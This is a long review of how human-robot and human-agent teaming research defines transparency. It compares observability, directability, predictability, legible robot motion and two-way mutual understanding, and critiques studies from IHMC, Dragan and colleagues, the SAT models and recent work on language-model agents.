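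What counts as "enough," however, depends on what the designer has foreseen, and the IHMC team's experience shows how easily a necessary control can look unnecessary. In the hose task, operators gave 99 percent of arm commands by dragging virtual arms to position the robot's. The remaining one percent went through an awkward interface that controlled the joints individually. A designer trying to simplify the system would have cut that interface, but Johnson and colleagues report that without it they would have failed three of the five hose runs.

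They kept the joint controls because they wanted more than one way of doing things, so the lesson is compatible with their method. But it does suggest that a designer should interpret "sufficient" generously for controls, since spare ones take little of the operator's attention as long as they stay out of the way. The stricter interpretation makes sense for the main display, where spare information takes attention all the time.

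The standard for observability also depends on who needs the information. Fong's operator needed one picture and one question. An engineer who later wanted to know why the robot had driven into a ditch would need a record of what the robot had sensed and how it had classified those readings, which a system designed only for the operator would not need to keep. Designers can meet both needs if the system records far more than it displays.

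Judging whether a display is sufficient raises the same difficulty as the word "afford" in the SAT definition. A picture of an obstacle meets the observability requirement only if people can judge the obstacle from it, and a photograph with nothing to show scale might mislead them. So the designer has to test the display on operators. Johnson and colleagues agree, and send every design to ordinary human factors evaluation after the analysis. Johnson and Vera (2019) later put some of the burden on the team members, both people and machines, who should know what information to share and when to ask for help.

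### A rival definition or a replacement

Observability, taken alone, seems to compete with the other definitions of transparency. Christoffersen and Woods used the term to mean that users can see what an agent is doing and what it will do next, which is very close to Endsley's 2003 definition. Researchers have also switched between the two terms. In the 2011 article, Johnson and colleagues listed "directability, transparency, and predictability" among the ten challenges. Their own three terms in 2014 were the same, except that "observability" replaced "transparency".

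The framework replaces the question of how transparent a robot is with the question of what each party needs from the other to get the work done. Transparency is one of several answers, and sometimes not the most important one. In the altitude case, the best fix may be software that keeps the pilot's limits, which would leave nothing to display.

Directability is the clearest sign of the change. An operator who can stop a robot but can't tell what it is doing has directability without observability, and won't know when to stop it. The operator in the second script had observability without directability. Saying that both lacked transparency would hide that the first needed a better display and the second needed better controls. Chen and colleagues blurred this distinction in 2014 when they listed both observability and directability as features of transparency, although their definition covers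 only observability.

It therefore seems best to treat observability as this theory's account of transparency, and directability as a separate requirement that transparency serves. The theory is then compatible with using the SAT levels to decide how to present the robot's plan, but the design is not finished once the operator understands that plan, because the operator must also be able to direct the robot.

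### How the Pentagon and its engineers took up the terms

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, used this vocabulary in its 2016 *Summer Study on Autonomy*. The study lists low observability, predictability, directability and auditability together as a barrier to trust in autonomous systems, and cites *Coactive Design* for the first three. The board points out that a machine may show its present state clearly but still give its teammates too little information to predict what comes next. It also wants teammates, human or machine, to be able to correct a system or stop it in time.

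The board added auditability. An auditable machine keeps a record that lets people understand the reasoning behind its decisions afterwards. The engineer in the ditch example needs such a record. The board was right to list auditability separately, because a commander or a court may want to know things that no teammate needed during the mission.

The board also expected observability and directability in the near term, and thought shared mental models and mutual predictability might be available in the long term. This order is reasonable because engineers can add a display or a stop command to an existing robot, whereas mutual predictability requires the robot to anticipate the person as well.

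MITRE, a non-profit that does engineering research for the US government, went further in turning the terms into instructions for engineers. Its *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) draws on a review of the research literature and groups its recommendations under ten themes, including observability, predictability, directability and common ground. The guide phrases each recommendation as something the automation "shall" do, the form that engineers use in contracts and specifications.

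In the guide, McDermott and colleagues define observability as "appropriate transparency" into what an automated partner is doing, and predictability as the transparency of its future intentions, states and activities. Their observability requirements include the system's goals, its reasoning, and its projections along with their uncertainty, so a system that met them would cover all three SAT levels. The guide treats directability separately, requiring that operators be able to redirect, override and stop the system.

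The guide also goes back to a general list of requirements, which Coactive Design was meant to avoid. McDermott and colleagues know that no system needs every item on the list, and they tell engineers to tailor it by interviewing at least three to five experienced people in each role that will use the system. Interviews are a sensible way to find out what people need, but they are less likely than an interdependence analysis to reveal what the robot will need from its operator, since the interviewees may never have worked with a robot.

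Some of the requirements are hard to test. An engineer can check whether a system displays its current goal, but it is much less clear how to check that it "shall understand the goals of the human users". Others conflict with each other. One requires the automation to behave as the operator expects under all circumstances, while the adaptability theme requires it to recognise unexpected situations and change course. A supply robot that turns back when it finds a bridge down has adapted well, but it will surprise an operator who expected it to cross.

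## Predictability as a property of behaviour

One of the many requirements in MITRE's guide is that automation behave as its operator expects. Other researchers treat this as the core of transparency. In their view, an agent is transparent if the people around it can foresee what it will do, whether they learned this from a screen, a briefing or weeks of watching it. A delivery robot with no display would be transparent if hospital staff knew that it always takes the left-hand lift and gives way to trolleys.

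Alonso and de la Puente (2018), in *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, reviewed what roboticists mean by transparency when people and robots share control of a task. They call transparency a kind of "suitcase word", Marvin Minsky's term for a word with several meanings packed into it. One of the most common meanings they found is the observability and predictability of a system's behaviour, which is close to Endsley's definition. Some of the definitions they quote cover only predictability. Miller, who wants operators to learn about a system before the action starts, wrote in 2014 that transparency is "essentially the opposite of unpredictability". Iden (2017) defined it as being able to anticipate a system's imminent actions from previous experience and current interaction.

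Iden's definition covers the hospital robot, which the SAT definition leaves out. Alonso and de la Puente, however, move back towards an interface-based view, writing that people usually consider transparency a property of interfaces because the main ways to improve it are interface design and training. But training isn't part of an interface, and transparency needn't be a property of the interface just because interface design can improve it.

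They also expect highly autonomous systems to be less predictable, and therefore possibly less transparent. That is often true, but a driverless metro train, which runs all day without help, is easier to predict than a car with a human driver. Predictability probably depends more on how many different situations require an agent to choose for itself than on whether anyone is helping it.

### Predictable motion and legible motion

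*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two senses in which people can foresee what a robot will do. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer would expect, given the robot's goal, and *legible* if it lets an observer infer the goal quickly and confidently. For example, when a robot is clearing a table, someone who knows which cup it will reach for can foresee how its hand will move, while someone who doesn't know has to work out the cup from the movement.

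Predictable motion is not always legible, though people had tended to assume it was. It is legible when there is only one thing the robot could be reaching for. If two cups stand close together, people expect a straight reach, but until late in the movement it could be a reach for either cup. A reach that swings out to one side looks odd but reveals the goal much sooner. Similarly, friends who opened someone's diary would expect the usual scrawl and be surprised to find the careful script that person uses on forms.

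The mathematics starts from an assumption taken from psychology, that people expect others to pursue their goals efficiently. Let C be the cost of a path in the observer's eyes, such as its length. The most predictable path to a known goal is the one with the lowest cost, and any path gets the score

predictability = exp(−C)

so each extra unit of cost divides the score by about 2.7.

Legibility runs the inference the other way, from path to goal. Suppose the hand started at S and has reached Q. Write V(Q, G) for the lowest cost of getting from Q to a goal G. The probability that the observer gives to G is then approximately

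P(G | path so far) = P(G) × exp(−C(path so far) − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(S, G)) ÷ Z

Here P(G) is how likely the observer thought the goal was beforehand, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula compares the cost of reaching G via the path so far with the cost of going straight there from the start. The more wasteful the path would be for reaching a goal, the less likely the observer thinks that goal is.

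The legibility score averages this probability, for the robot's real goal G*, over the whole movement:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is largest at the start of the movement (for example, T − t for a movement that lasts T seconds), so a path scores well if it reveals the goal early.

For example, suppose cups A and B are equally likely goals, and the cost of reaching each from the hand's starting point is 10. The hand follows a path with a cost of 5, leaving a cost of 6 to reach A or 8 to reach B. Cup A's score is exp(−5 − 6 + 10) = exp(−1), or about 0.37, and cup B's is exp(−5 − 8 + 10) = exp(−3), or about 0.05. Cup A's share of the total is 88 percent. The table compares this path with three others, using distance as the cost and assuming the cups are about 25 degrees apart as seen from the start.

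| Path so far | Cost so far | Left to A | Left to B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between the cups | 5 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 50% |
| Straight towards A | 5 | 5 | 5.9 | 71% |
| Bending out on A's side | 5 | 6 | 8 | 88% |
| Far off to A's side, at right angles | 25 | 26.9 | 30.6 | 98% |

The bending reach has a total cost of 11, compared with 10 for the straight one. Halfway through the motion, the observer is 88 percent sure of the goal if the reach bends and 71 percent sure if it is straight. But the bending reach's predictability score is 37 percent of the straight one's.

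The last row shows a flaw in the model. A hand that has travelled 25 units away from a cup 10 units off looks broken, yet the formula makes A almost certain, because it only compares the cups with each other and doesn't allow for the hand reaching for neither. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) showed in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* that a robot maximising this score can become arbitrarily unpredictable. They cap the cost of the path, so the robot can exaggerate only within that limit.

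The percentages also depend on the unit of cost. Doubling every cost in the main example raises the 88 percent to 98 percent. The unit in effect represents how strictly the observer expects the robot to be efficient, and only tests on people can show how strict that expectation is.

### How observers judged the two kinds of motion

Dragan and colleagues tested the distinction on 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a character reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. The character was a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human actor with their head cropped out so that their gaze would not reveal the goal. Each character made a straight reach and an exaggerated one.

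To measure predictability, the researchers told people the goal, asked them to draw the path they expected, and then asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. To measure legibility, they asked other people to stop the video as soon as they knew which object the character wanted.

The straight reach matched expectations better, by 0.8 points on average (F(1, 310) = 21.88, p < .001). The exaggerated reach was easier to read, averaging 6.75 against 5.73 for the straight reach (p = .019) on a score that gave zero for a wrong guess and more for an earlier correct one. Random guessing would have averaged 2.5. Each reach therefore did better on one of the two qualities, but both effects were small, with the type of path accounting for about 2 percent of the variation in people's answers in each case.

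The straight reach was clearly more predictable than the exaggerated one only for the dot. For HERB, people found the exaggerated reach at least as close to what they expected. For the human actor, the 2014 article reports that the straight reach was more predictable but gives an adjusted p-value of 0.28, which would not be significant, so either the figure or the claim is wrong.

HERB is the only actual robot of the three. The researchers asked five more people how they thought it would reach for the bottle, and all five answered differently. One expected it to come in from the side, because its hand was so big that it would otherwise knock over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third expected it to grasp the bottle from above. No single path could have been predictable to all five, so a designer can't make a robot predictable without knowing who will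 be watching it.

Some experience with the robot may narrow these differences. In another study, reported in Dragan's (2015) doctoral thesis, 16 people first watched HERB reach for an object in a different position. About 70 percent then chose the straight reach as closer to what they expected. The thesis gives a p-value of .025, but 11 of 16 people choosing the straight reach would give about .1, so the test either used more than one answer per person or contains a mistake. The result fits Iden's definition, which suggests that previous experience makes behaviour easier to anticipate, but it is weak support.

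Dragan and Srinivasa then tested the cap on exaggeration by showing the dot moving along seven paths, from straight to extremely exaggerated. Across 297 responses, moderate exaggeration made the goal much easier to infer, this time with a fairly large effect (η² = .2), but exaggerating beyond a certain point brought no further gain. Another 90 people saw only the first half of a path. Those shown the most extreme path were less confident than those shown a moderate one, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object.

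All these participants watched slowed-down videos with two marked objects and had no other task. A warehouse worker glancing up from a task does not have the robot's possible goals marked out in this way. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, a 2025 study, cites work in which legible motion improved people's comfort, trust and sense of safety, and led them to give more informative feedback. The feedback matters most here because a person who can tell early what a robot is trying to do can correct it early.

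### Predictable for unknown reasons

People can predict what a system will do without understanding why. Suppose a car's automation always brakes under one particular bridge because its software mistakes the bridge's shadow for an obstacle. After a week, the driver expects this and presses the accelerator without thinking, but doesn't know why the car brakes. One morning a lorry has broken down under the bridge. This time the braking is warranted, but the driver accelerates as usual.

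The driver correctly predicted that the car would brake that morning too, but did not know why it braked and so could not tell a false alarm from a real one. The HOLD mode on flight 214 behaved just as regularly, but that did not help a pilot who did not know the rule it followed.

The same worry comes up in debates about weapons. In its summary of *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a 2020 study of military AI, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2021) describes two requirements: AI should do what people expect, and it should do so "for intelligible reasons". Predictable behaviour can also coexist with harmful contact, as Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, which lists safety as a separate requirement.

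Miller or Iden could reply that the driver never really found the car predictable, because someone who could predict it properly would also know what it does when there is a lorry and when the shadow is gone. This is fair, but it widens the definition. Watching a system shows how it behaves in conditions that have already occurred. To predict its behaviour in new conditions, a person needs to know what it responds to, and that is already a good part of understanding it. Predictability in this wider sense is nearly sufficient, but only because it includes the understanding that Endsley's definition lists separately. The narrower sense is enough for a lift, because the conditions in a lift shaft hardly change.

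### Surprising and understood at once

People can understand an action even if it was not predictable. If two people are carrying a sofa downstairs and the one in front stops suddenly, the other is surprised but understands on seeing a cat on the stairs. The exaggerated reach for the cup is a milder example, since people expected that movement less but understood it sooner. A search drone that leaves its route can also be understood if its operator can see the stranded people it has turned towards.

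Someone who equates transparency with predictability can object that the carrier was predictable all along, since anyone would expect a person to avoid treading on a cat, and only the cat was a surprise. This is partly right, because an action can be unpredictable as a movement and predictable as a way of pursuing a known goal. But the person at the top of the stairs did not foresee the stop. They made sense of it afterwards, from what they knew of their partner's aims and could see of the stairs. An operator who can do the same with a robot understands it, even when they expected none of its movements.

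An observer who has seen the start of a legible movement can anticipate the rest, though they could not have anticipated the start. Iden's definition fits this case better than Miller's because it mentions current interaction. Johnson and colleagues may have placed legibility under predictability because both let one party plan around the other.

Surprising movement helps an observer only up to a point, though. People who watched the most exaggerated paths began to doubt that the dot was heading for either object. A legible movement works by departing from what the observer expects, so the observer must have an expectation. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game that included a move no human player would have been expected to make. The move was strong, but an onlooker who could not see why could not tell it from a blunder. Operators in that position must either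 trust the agent blindly or override it, and this will happen often with drones that leave their routes for good reasons.

The most workable requirement for agents with real freedom of action is probably that their goals and limits be predictable. Their routes to those goals can then vary, as long as an observer can understand them. The policies that Klein, Woods and colleagues describe are one way to set such limits.

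### Agents that learn or act differently each time

Staff can learn a hospital robot's habits only if it behaves consistently. Agents built on large language models may handle the same request differently from one attempt to the next. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent attempted two sets of tasks, one of general research and file handling and one of customer service. It attempted each task five times, and the researchers turned off the setting that deliberately adds randomness wherever the model allowed it.

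Rabanser and colleagues scored how consistent an agent's outcomes were on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Scores were low across all the models, so an agent that could solve a task often failed when it tried again. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. The researchers suggest this is because larger models have more ways of solving a problem.

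An agent that fails all five times also scores 1. Like the car under the bridge, it is perfectly regular and always wrong. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge more generally that an agent could do well on their measures "while still pursuing goals misaligned with user intent".

One study of AI agents uses "predictability" to mean how well an agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail. An agent is calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on about 70 percent of the tasks for which it reports 70 percent confidence. It discriminates well if it reports higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that succeeds on 70 percent of tasks and reports 70 percent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which answers to check. In the study, recent models were clearly better calibrated than older ones. Their discrimination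 had generally improved on customer service tasks but not on research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse.

For someone who delegates a task and checks the result, this kind of predictability may matter more than knowing the agent's next step. It is less useful to a person working beside a robot arm, who needs to know where the arm is going.

Robot arms increasingly learn their movements too, some with *diffusion* models, which produce a movement by starting from random noise and refining it step by step. The 2025 paper *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* applies the distinction between predictable and legible motion to these systems. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, a 2026 paper, criticises an earlier system for ignoring how ambiguous the scene is and for needing someone to set the strength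 of its guidance by hand. Ambiguity matters because if the cups stood at opposite ends of the table, a straight reach would already reveal the goal, and exaggerating it would only waste time.

Researchers have also studied the legibility of whole plans rather than single movements, as in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, another 2026 paper. The order of a robot's actions can reveal its goal, just as the curve of its arm can. A kitchen robot that fetches yeast first reveals more about what it is making than one that fetches a bowl first. A robot can also use the same mathematics to hide its goal. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, also from 2026, describes how to plan movements meant to make the goal transparent to some observers and opaque to others at the same time.

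Pagliarani and colleagues propose learning what people expect from demonstrations instead of assuming a cost function, as the researchers did with HERB when they misjudged people's expectations. People would demonstrate how they would carry out a movement, and the robot would be scored by how probable its movement is under a statistical model fitted to those demonstrations. When people step in to stop or correct the robot, the model would lower the probability of movements like the one they interrupted. Pagliarani and colleagues admit that the score would depend on whose demonstrations were used, and they leave testing to later research.

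They also warn against judging a robot by its average behaviour, because one unexplained lunge may outweigh many ordinary trials. They want a learning robot to fall back on simple, recognisable behaviour when it is outside the conditions its makers have tested. The robot could then vary a good deal in its normal work and still be dependable in untested conditions. For example, a supply robot might take a different road each day but always stop and call its operator when the road runs out.

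Like Fong's robot, this one would have to recognise when it is uncertain. Rabanser and colleagues' results on discrimination are discouraging, but they tested software agents, not robots, and asked the agents how confident they were only after the task.

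## Transparency as mutual understanding

Some researchers define transparency as mutual understanding. In their view, it belongs to the relationship between a particular person and a particular agent, so the agent also needs a usable understanding of the person. They start from cases like a supply robot that stops and calls its operator because the road has run out. The right message depends on who answers. An operator who has been watching the robot's camera needs to know only that it has stopped. One who has just come back from another task also needs to know where the robot is, where it was going and why it left the main road.

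That last step doesn't necessarily follow. A designer can find out in advance what operators know and build the display around it, as Endsley recommends, and the robot then needs no model of the operators. This works if operators' knowledge stays much the same, but not if their knowledge or aims change during the task, because the designer is no longer there to adjust the display.

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues give another reason for mutual understanding in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, their 2018 revision of the SAT model. A human can't intervene effectively without knowing the agent's plan, reasoning and expected result, and an agent can't make the best plan without understanding the human's intent, constraints and overall objective. The second requirement concerns the quality of the agent's plan, though, and an agent could know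 its operator's aims perfectly while the operator still had no insight into its plan. The agent's understanding of the operator improves transparency only when it changes what the agent tells the operator, or when the operator can see what the agent has understood.

### Three things under one name

Researchers use "bidirectional transparency" to mean at least three things. The squad robot that mistook crawling soldiers for soldiers under fire can illustrate all of them.

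- *The agent reports its view of the person.* The robot's display shows what it takes the squad to be doing. This is Lyons's robot-of-human transparency.
- *The person informs the agent.* A soldier presses a button to tell the robot that nobody is shooting.
- *Both hold compatible models of the task.* The soldiers and the robot all expect the squad to crawl under the obstacle while the robot drives around it and meets them on the far side.

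Any of these can exist without the others. A soldier who sees the mistaken icon and has no button knows what is wrong but can't correct it. Without the icon, a soldier could press the button but couldn't tell whether the robot had registered the correction. After a month of patrols, the soldiers and the robot might coordinate at the obstacle without exchanging any messages.

Mental models can be compatible without being identical. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019), in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, describe a shared mental model as the overlap in knowledge that human and agent need to collaborate, while each keeps its own specialised functions. The soldiers and the robot need to be able to predict what the other will do at the obstacle, but they can do this without the soldiers knowing how the robot computes a route or the robot representing why the soldiers dislike open ground.

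A designer can check the icon and the button by looking at the interface, but checking for compatible models takes more work. A researcher could pause the exercise, ask the soldiers what they expect the robot to do next, and compare their answers with its plan. The researcher could then compare the robot's forecast of the squad's movements with what the soldiers intend to do. Tests of situation awareness normally include only the first comparison.

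### Why the SAT model needed revising

The 2018 paper reviews three military research programmes that had used the 2014 SAT model: the squad robot, an assistant called RoboLeader that recommended route changes for a convoy, and IMPACT, which planned missions for several unmanned vehicles. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues concluded that the model worked but might not be enough for complex military environments, where the information also had to change with the situation, pass in both directions and suit the operator's role in a shared decision.

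In research with RoboLeader, giving operators a short reason for a recommended route change, such as dense fog ahead, made them less complacent when they knew little about the alternative route. When they already had information about both routes, the effect of giving reasons varied from person to person, and people prone to complacency seemed to do worse with them. The right amount of explanation therefore depended partly on what the operator already knew, which changes during a mission. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues concluded that tailoring explanations to the operator would require two-way communication.

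The agents were changing too, since some could now learn from people or at least interpret what people told them. But the experiments behind the model had tested only static decisions. Barnes and colleagues, including Chen, write that each trial represented a single moment and didn't depend on earlier trials.

### How goals, reasoning and projections change one another

In the 2014 model, the three levels were categories of information for a display. In the revised Dynamic SAT model, they are also parts of the agent's decision-making, and a change in one part changes the others. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary autonomous vehicle that has to visit a tree and a sign. The links below are roughly in the order the vehicle meets them.

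| Link | What happens to the vehicle |
|---|---|
| Goals to projections | It chooses the tree, so it now predicts reaching the tree and not the sign |
| Goals to reasoning | It considers only what helps or hinders the trip to the tree |
| Reasoning to projections | It meets an obstruction and revises its prediction |
| Projections to reasoning | Having reached the tree, it uses what it has learned about the ground and its own handling |
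| Reasoning to goals | It plans a route to the sign that avoids the obstruction |
| Projections to goals | It gets stuck in mud, notices that this doesn't match its prediction and makes getting out its new goal |

In the model, the top three links are feed-forward and the bottom three are feedback. The new goal of getting out of the mud restarts the feed-forward.

The levels can be displayed independently, but inside the agent they depend on one another. Suppose the vehicle's screen changes the goal to "get free" but still shows the old arrival time at the sign. Each item was accurate when it appeared, but together they mislead. An operator who sees only a later arrival time also can't tell whether the vehicle has met an obstacle or changed its goal.

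### The human's privileged route

Rocks and mud affect the vehicle only through what it detects and predicts. A human teammate can have what Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues call a privileged loop into the agent's decisions, which lets the teammate change the plan, question the reasoning or correct the prediction at any time. The operator might tell the vehicle to visit the sign first, or point out that the obstruction is only a tarpaulin or that the road beyond the tree has flooded.

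In a military example from Barnes and colleagues, an agent has sent a ground robot to watch a bridge, but the robot falls behind schedule just as watching the bridge becomes more urgent. The operator can raise the importance of timeliness and judge the agent's revised plan, or suggest sending a drone and let the agent work out the consequences.

These researchers call the human the senior partner, and want the human to keep ultimate authority so that responsibility for dangerous decisions stays with people. Mutual understanding in their sense therefore allows an unequal relationship, in which the agent can influence the human's decision by supplying information, but the human can change the agent's decision outright.

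An agent that learns at the bridge that timeliness now matters more can apply this later, for example if the drone runs low on fuel, while an agent that is only ordered to send a drone learns much less about what the operator wants. In joint-activity theory, both options are forms of directability, but only the change of priority also improves the agent's understanding of the person. The revised SAT model treats them as two uses of the same route, so a system with only override buttons could seem to satisfy it.

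In 2018, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues predicted that two-way communication would preserve the advantages of transparency without giving operators too much information, but none of the three programmes had tested this. They also thought it could reduce human bias, citing a 1997 study of flight planning in which 36 percent of the people who saw a poor recommendation before exploring for themselves went on to choose it. That result supports letting people think before they see a recommendation at least as well as it supports having them converse with the agent.

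### Understanding built over a system's life

Holder and colleagues take a practitioner's view of the same idea. They define bidirectional transparency as the ability of both human and AI agents to access the information they need about the team and their interdependent work, understand what it means and project what will follow. These are roughly Endsley's three levels, applied to both parties. The definition is hard to check for the AI. A system that stores an operator's priorities has access to them, but Holder and colleagues don't give a test for whether it understands them.

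Holder and colleagues' more useful contribution is to ask when the understanding develops. They consider six stages: conceptual design; the design of hardware, software and interfaces; marketing; training; operational use; and updating. People form expectations of a system well before they use it, so a demonstration on carefully chosen data can damage their understanding for a long time. Trainers often use perfected data as well. Holder and colleagues recommend training people with real data from their own site and letting them see the system fail before they depend on it.

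They describe how users judge a vision system very harshly when it labels a flagpole as a person, apparently because no human would make that mistake and users expect an AI partner to err as people do. The error may be a poor indication of how well the system finds actual people. But a user who doesn't know how the system's errors differ from a person's has no good way to decide when to rely on it.

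Citing Chen, Holder and colleagues note that far fewer studies have examined transparency from the user to the AI than from the AI to the user. They suggest several practical ways to support it:

- Let users adjust the system, for example by choosing whether it should miss fewer targets or raise fewer false alarms.
- When human and AI disagree about what to do, give the human a way to record why.
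- Monitor how well the system interprets what different users tell it.
- Send users' feedback to the developers as well as to the system.

Sending feedback to developers means that they, rather than the machine, have to understand the operators. If operators keep overriding a route planner because it ignores a river that floods in spring, the developers can learn this and change the next version. This is slow and doesn't help an operator whose aims changed ten minutes ago, but the machine can be much simpler. Much of the support for these recommendations comes from practical experience rather than experiments, so they are better used as a list of places to look for problems than as proven remedies.

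### A robot trainer that asks questions

Aharony, Krakovski and Edan (2024), in *A transparency-based action model implemented in a robotic physical trainer*, tested a robot that acts on information from its user. Gymmy, a small humanoid torso with a camera, demonstrates upper-body exercises to older adults and counts their correct repetitions. The researchers defined three levels, each of which added information and also changed how the robot set the number of repetitions:

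- *Low*: Gymmy names the exercise, explains it and counts. It picks the number of repetitions at random.
- *Medium*: The user supplies information at the start. Gymmy uses it to set the number and explains why it chose the exercise.
- *High*: Gymmy also adjusts the number to the user's performance, and describes the whole session in advance.

At the high level, Gymmy tells users it is raising the next target because they did well. Halfway through, it asks whether they want more repetitions, fewer or the same. Users therefore learn how Gymmy judged their performance and can tell it what they prefer.

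In a pilot study, 51 engineering students couldn't reliably tell the three levels apart, so the researchers dropped the medium level. In a second pilot, with ten students, the high level scored better than the low one for usefulness but not for ease of use or attitude. The main experiment involved 21 people aged 75 to 85 who lived in an independent-living facility. Each trained once at the low level and once at the high level, in random order, and rated the robot on seven-point scales.

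| Measure | Low | High | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 5.03 | 5.77 | .011 |
| Ease of use | 6.02 | 6.20 | .011 |
| Attitude | 6.04 | 6.23 | .027 |
| Intention to use | 5.80 | 6.13 | .068 |
| Share of repetitions completed | 65% | 73% | .068 |

These figures cover only 15 people, because Aharony and colleagues removed two participants over technical problems and four who hadn't noticed a difference between the levels. But the extra information evidently made no impression on those four, which is evidence about the design, and leaving them out makes the high level look better than it was.

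The larger problem is that the levels differ in two ways. People may have preferred the high level because Gymmy explained itself, or because it set targets that suited them instead of picking numbers at random. Testing a trainer that adapted its targets without explaining them would separate these effects. The completion rate has a similar weakness. It divides the repetitions a person completed by the number the robot asked for, so a robot that lowers its target for a tired user raises that user's score even if the user does no extra exercise.

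The ease-of-use score combined a question about whether people had understood the robot with one about whether they felt it understood them. The score was higher at the high level (5.60 against 5.27, p = .011). This is the closest the study comes to measuring mutual understanding, but it only measures how people felt. The researchers didn't ask whether people could predict the robot's next target or whether the robot had judged their fitness correctly.

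### Whether human and robot are too unlike

Some researchers in human–robot interaction object to diagrams that show the human and the robot as matching halves joined by a double-headed arrow. People and robots perceive, reason and communicate differently, and these diagrams hide that. A robot may detect heat that people can't see and miss a gesture that a child would notice. When a robot speaks fluently, people expect it to understand speech equally well, although speech production has been easier to build than speech understanding. A manufacturer can also change a robot overnight with a software update, which has no real equivalent in a human partner. If a model leaves out these differences, designers won't foresee the misunderstandings they cause.

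Barnes and colleagues accept most of this, although two of them, Chen and Lakhmani, worked on the revised SAT model. They write that human teams are only a metaphor for people working with agents. Agents reason from formal representations such as rules and probabilities, while people also use rough shortcuts, emotion and imagery. Agents also lack a *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute thoughts, desires and intentions to others, so they struggle to anticipate what a person will need to know.

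The objection does weaken the revised SAT model in one respect. In the model, the human and the agent each share their goals, reasoning and projections, as if both could supply the same kind of information. A route planner can list the weights it gave to time and fuel. Operators can't inspect their own judgement in that way, so their account of it may be incomplete or wrong. An agent that treats this account as a complete list of the operator's priorities will plan badly while appearing to have understood them.

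Coactive Design avoids this mistake. Johnson and colleagues write that the same design considerations apply to both partners, although their capabilities may differ. Their diagram gives the robot and the human different internal processes, and they say they aren't advocating either one. The same design question can have very different answers for the two partners. In the obstacle example, the operator needed a picture of the obstacle, and the robot needed only a yes or a no.

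A related paper, *Interdependence as a Framework for Common Ground in Joint activity* (2016), explains why designers should consider the robot. People learn to maintain and repair common ground over a lifetime of dealing with others, but a robot can do it only if its designers build in that ability. The robot needs only the knowledge that the work depends on. At the obstacle, it needs to know whether its operator thinks it can drive through, but not what mood the operator is in.

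This seems a good answer to the charge that a two-way requirement presupposes two similar minds, but it doesn't deal with false expectations. Designers could give the robot everything it needs and still leave the operator believing that the robot heard a remark made to someone else in the room. As part of the method, they would also need to ask what the operator will wrongly assume the robot knows. The breakdown that Klein and colleagues described among people also starts with a wrong assumption about what someone else knows.

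### Common ground with agents built on language models

The objection still seems to apply to many uses of agents built on language models, even though these agents can hold a conversation. *Humans' ALMANAC* (2026), which introduces a dataset on human collaboration, notes that in many current uses they respond to instructions without actively inferring what their partners intend or how their partners' thinking is changing.

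Psychologists have a standard task for studying how two people build common ground. One partner, the director, describes a series of unfamiliar objects so that the other, the matcher, can pick them out and put them in order. In early rounds, a pair may need several sentences for each object. Once both partners have accepted a description, they can shorten it to a few words that would mean little to an outsider. Researchers call such an agreement on how to describe an object a *conceptual pact*.

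Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, ran this task with people and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in every combination of roles. The director described 12 baskets in a set order, and the matcher chose them from a set of 16. Partners could exchange unlimited text messages. Each pair played four rounds with the same baskets in a new order each time. People knew that their partner might be an AI, but not whether it was. On average, the 89 pairs changed as follows from one round to the next.

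| Director and matcher | Pairs | Accuracy (percentage points) | Words used to describe the baskets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 32 | +4.0 | −36.6 |
| Human and AI | 22 | −1.1 (not significant) | −32.0 |
| AI and human | 17 | −15.3 | −37.3 |
| AI and AI | 18 | −5.3 | −1.8 (not significant) |

Human pairs used fewer words and became more accurate, which is the usual sign of growing common ground. When the AI directed a human, the descriptions shrank about as fast, but accuracy fell by roughly 15 points a round. Those pairs also reused fewer of the previous round's words as they went on. Accuracy probably fell because the AI shortened its descriptions without keeping the words its partner had already understood. Zeng and colleagues had told the AI to be concise, which may have encouraged this.

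They turned off the model's reasoning so that it would reply at a conversational pace, so the results describe one model from late 2025 working quickly. A model given time to reason might do better. They also cite Jones and colleagues (2026), who found a similar pattern in a game without free conversation. Pairs of humans and pairs of AIs both improved with practice, while mixed pairs did poorly, even when the researchers prompted the AI to write more like a person.

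Two AIs may get good results together without common ground. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) compares real pairs of agents with artificial pairs that had no shared history. The agents' wording overlapped almost completely in both kinds of pair, probably because they would describe the objects that way to anyone. Human pairs developed wording that became more specific to their partner over time. An agent's use of familiar vocabulary is therefore not reliable evidence that it has understood an operator.

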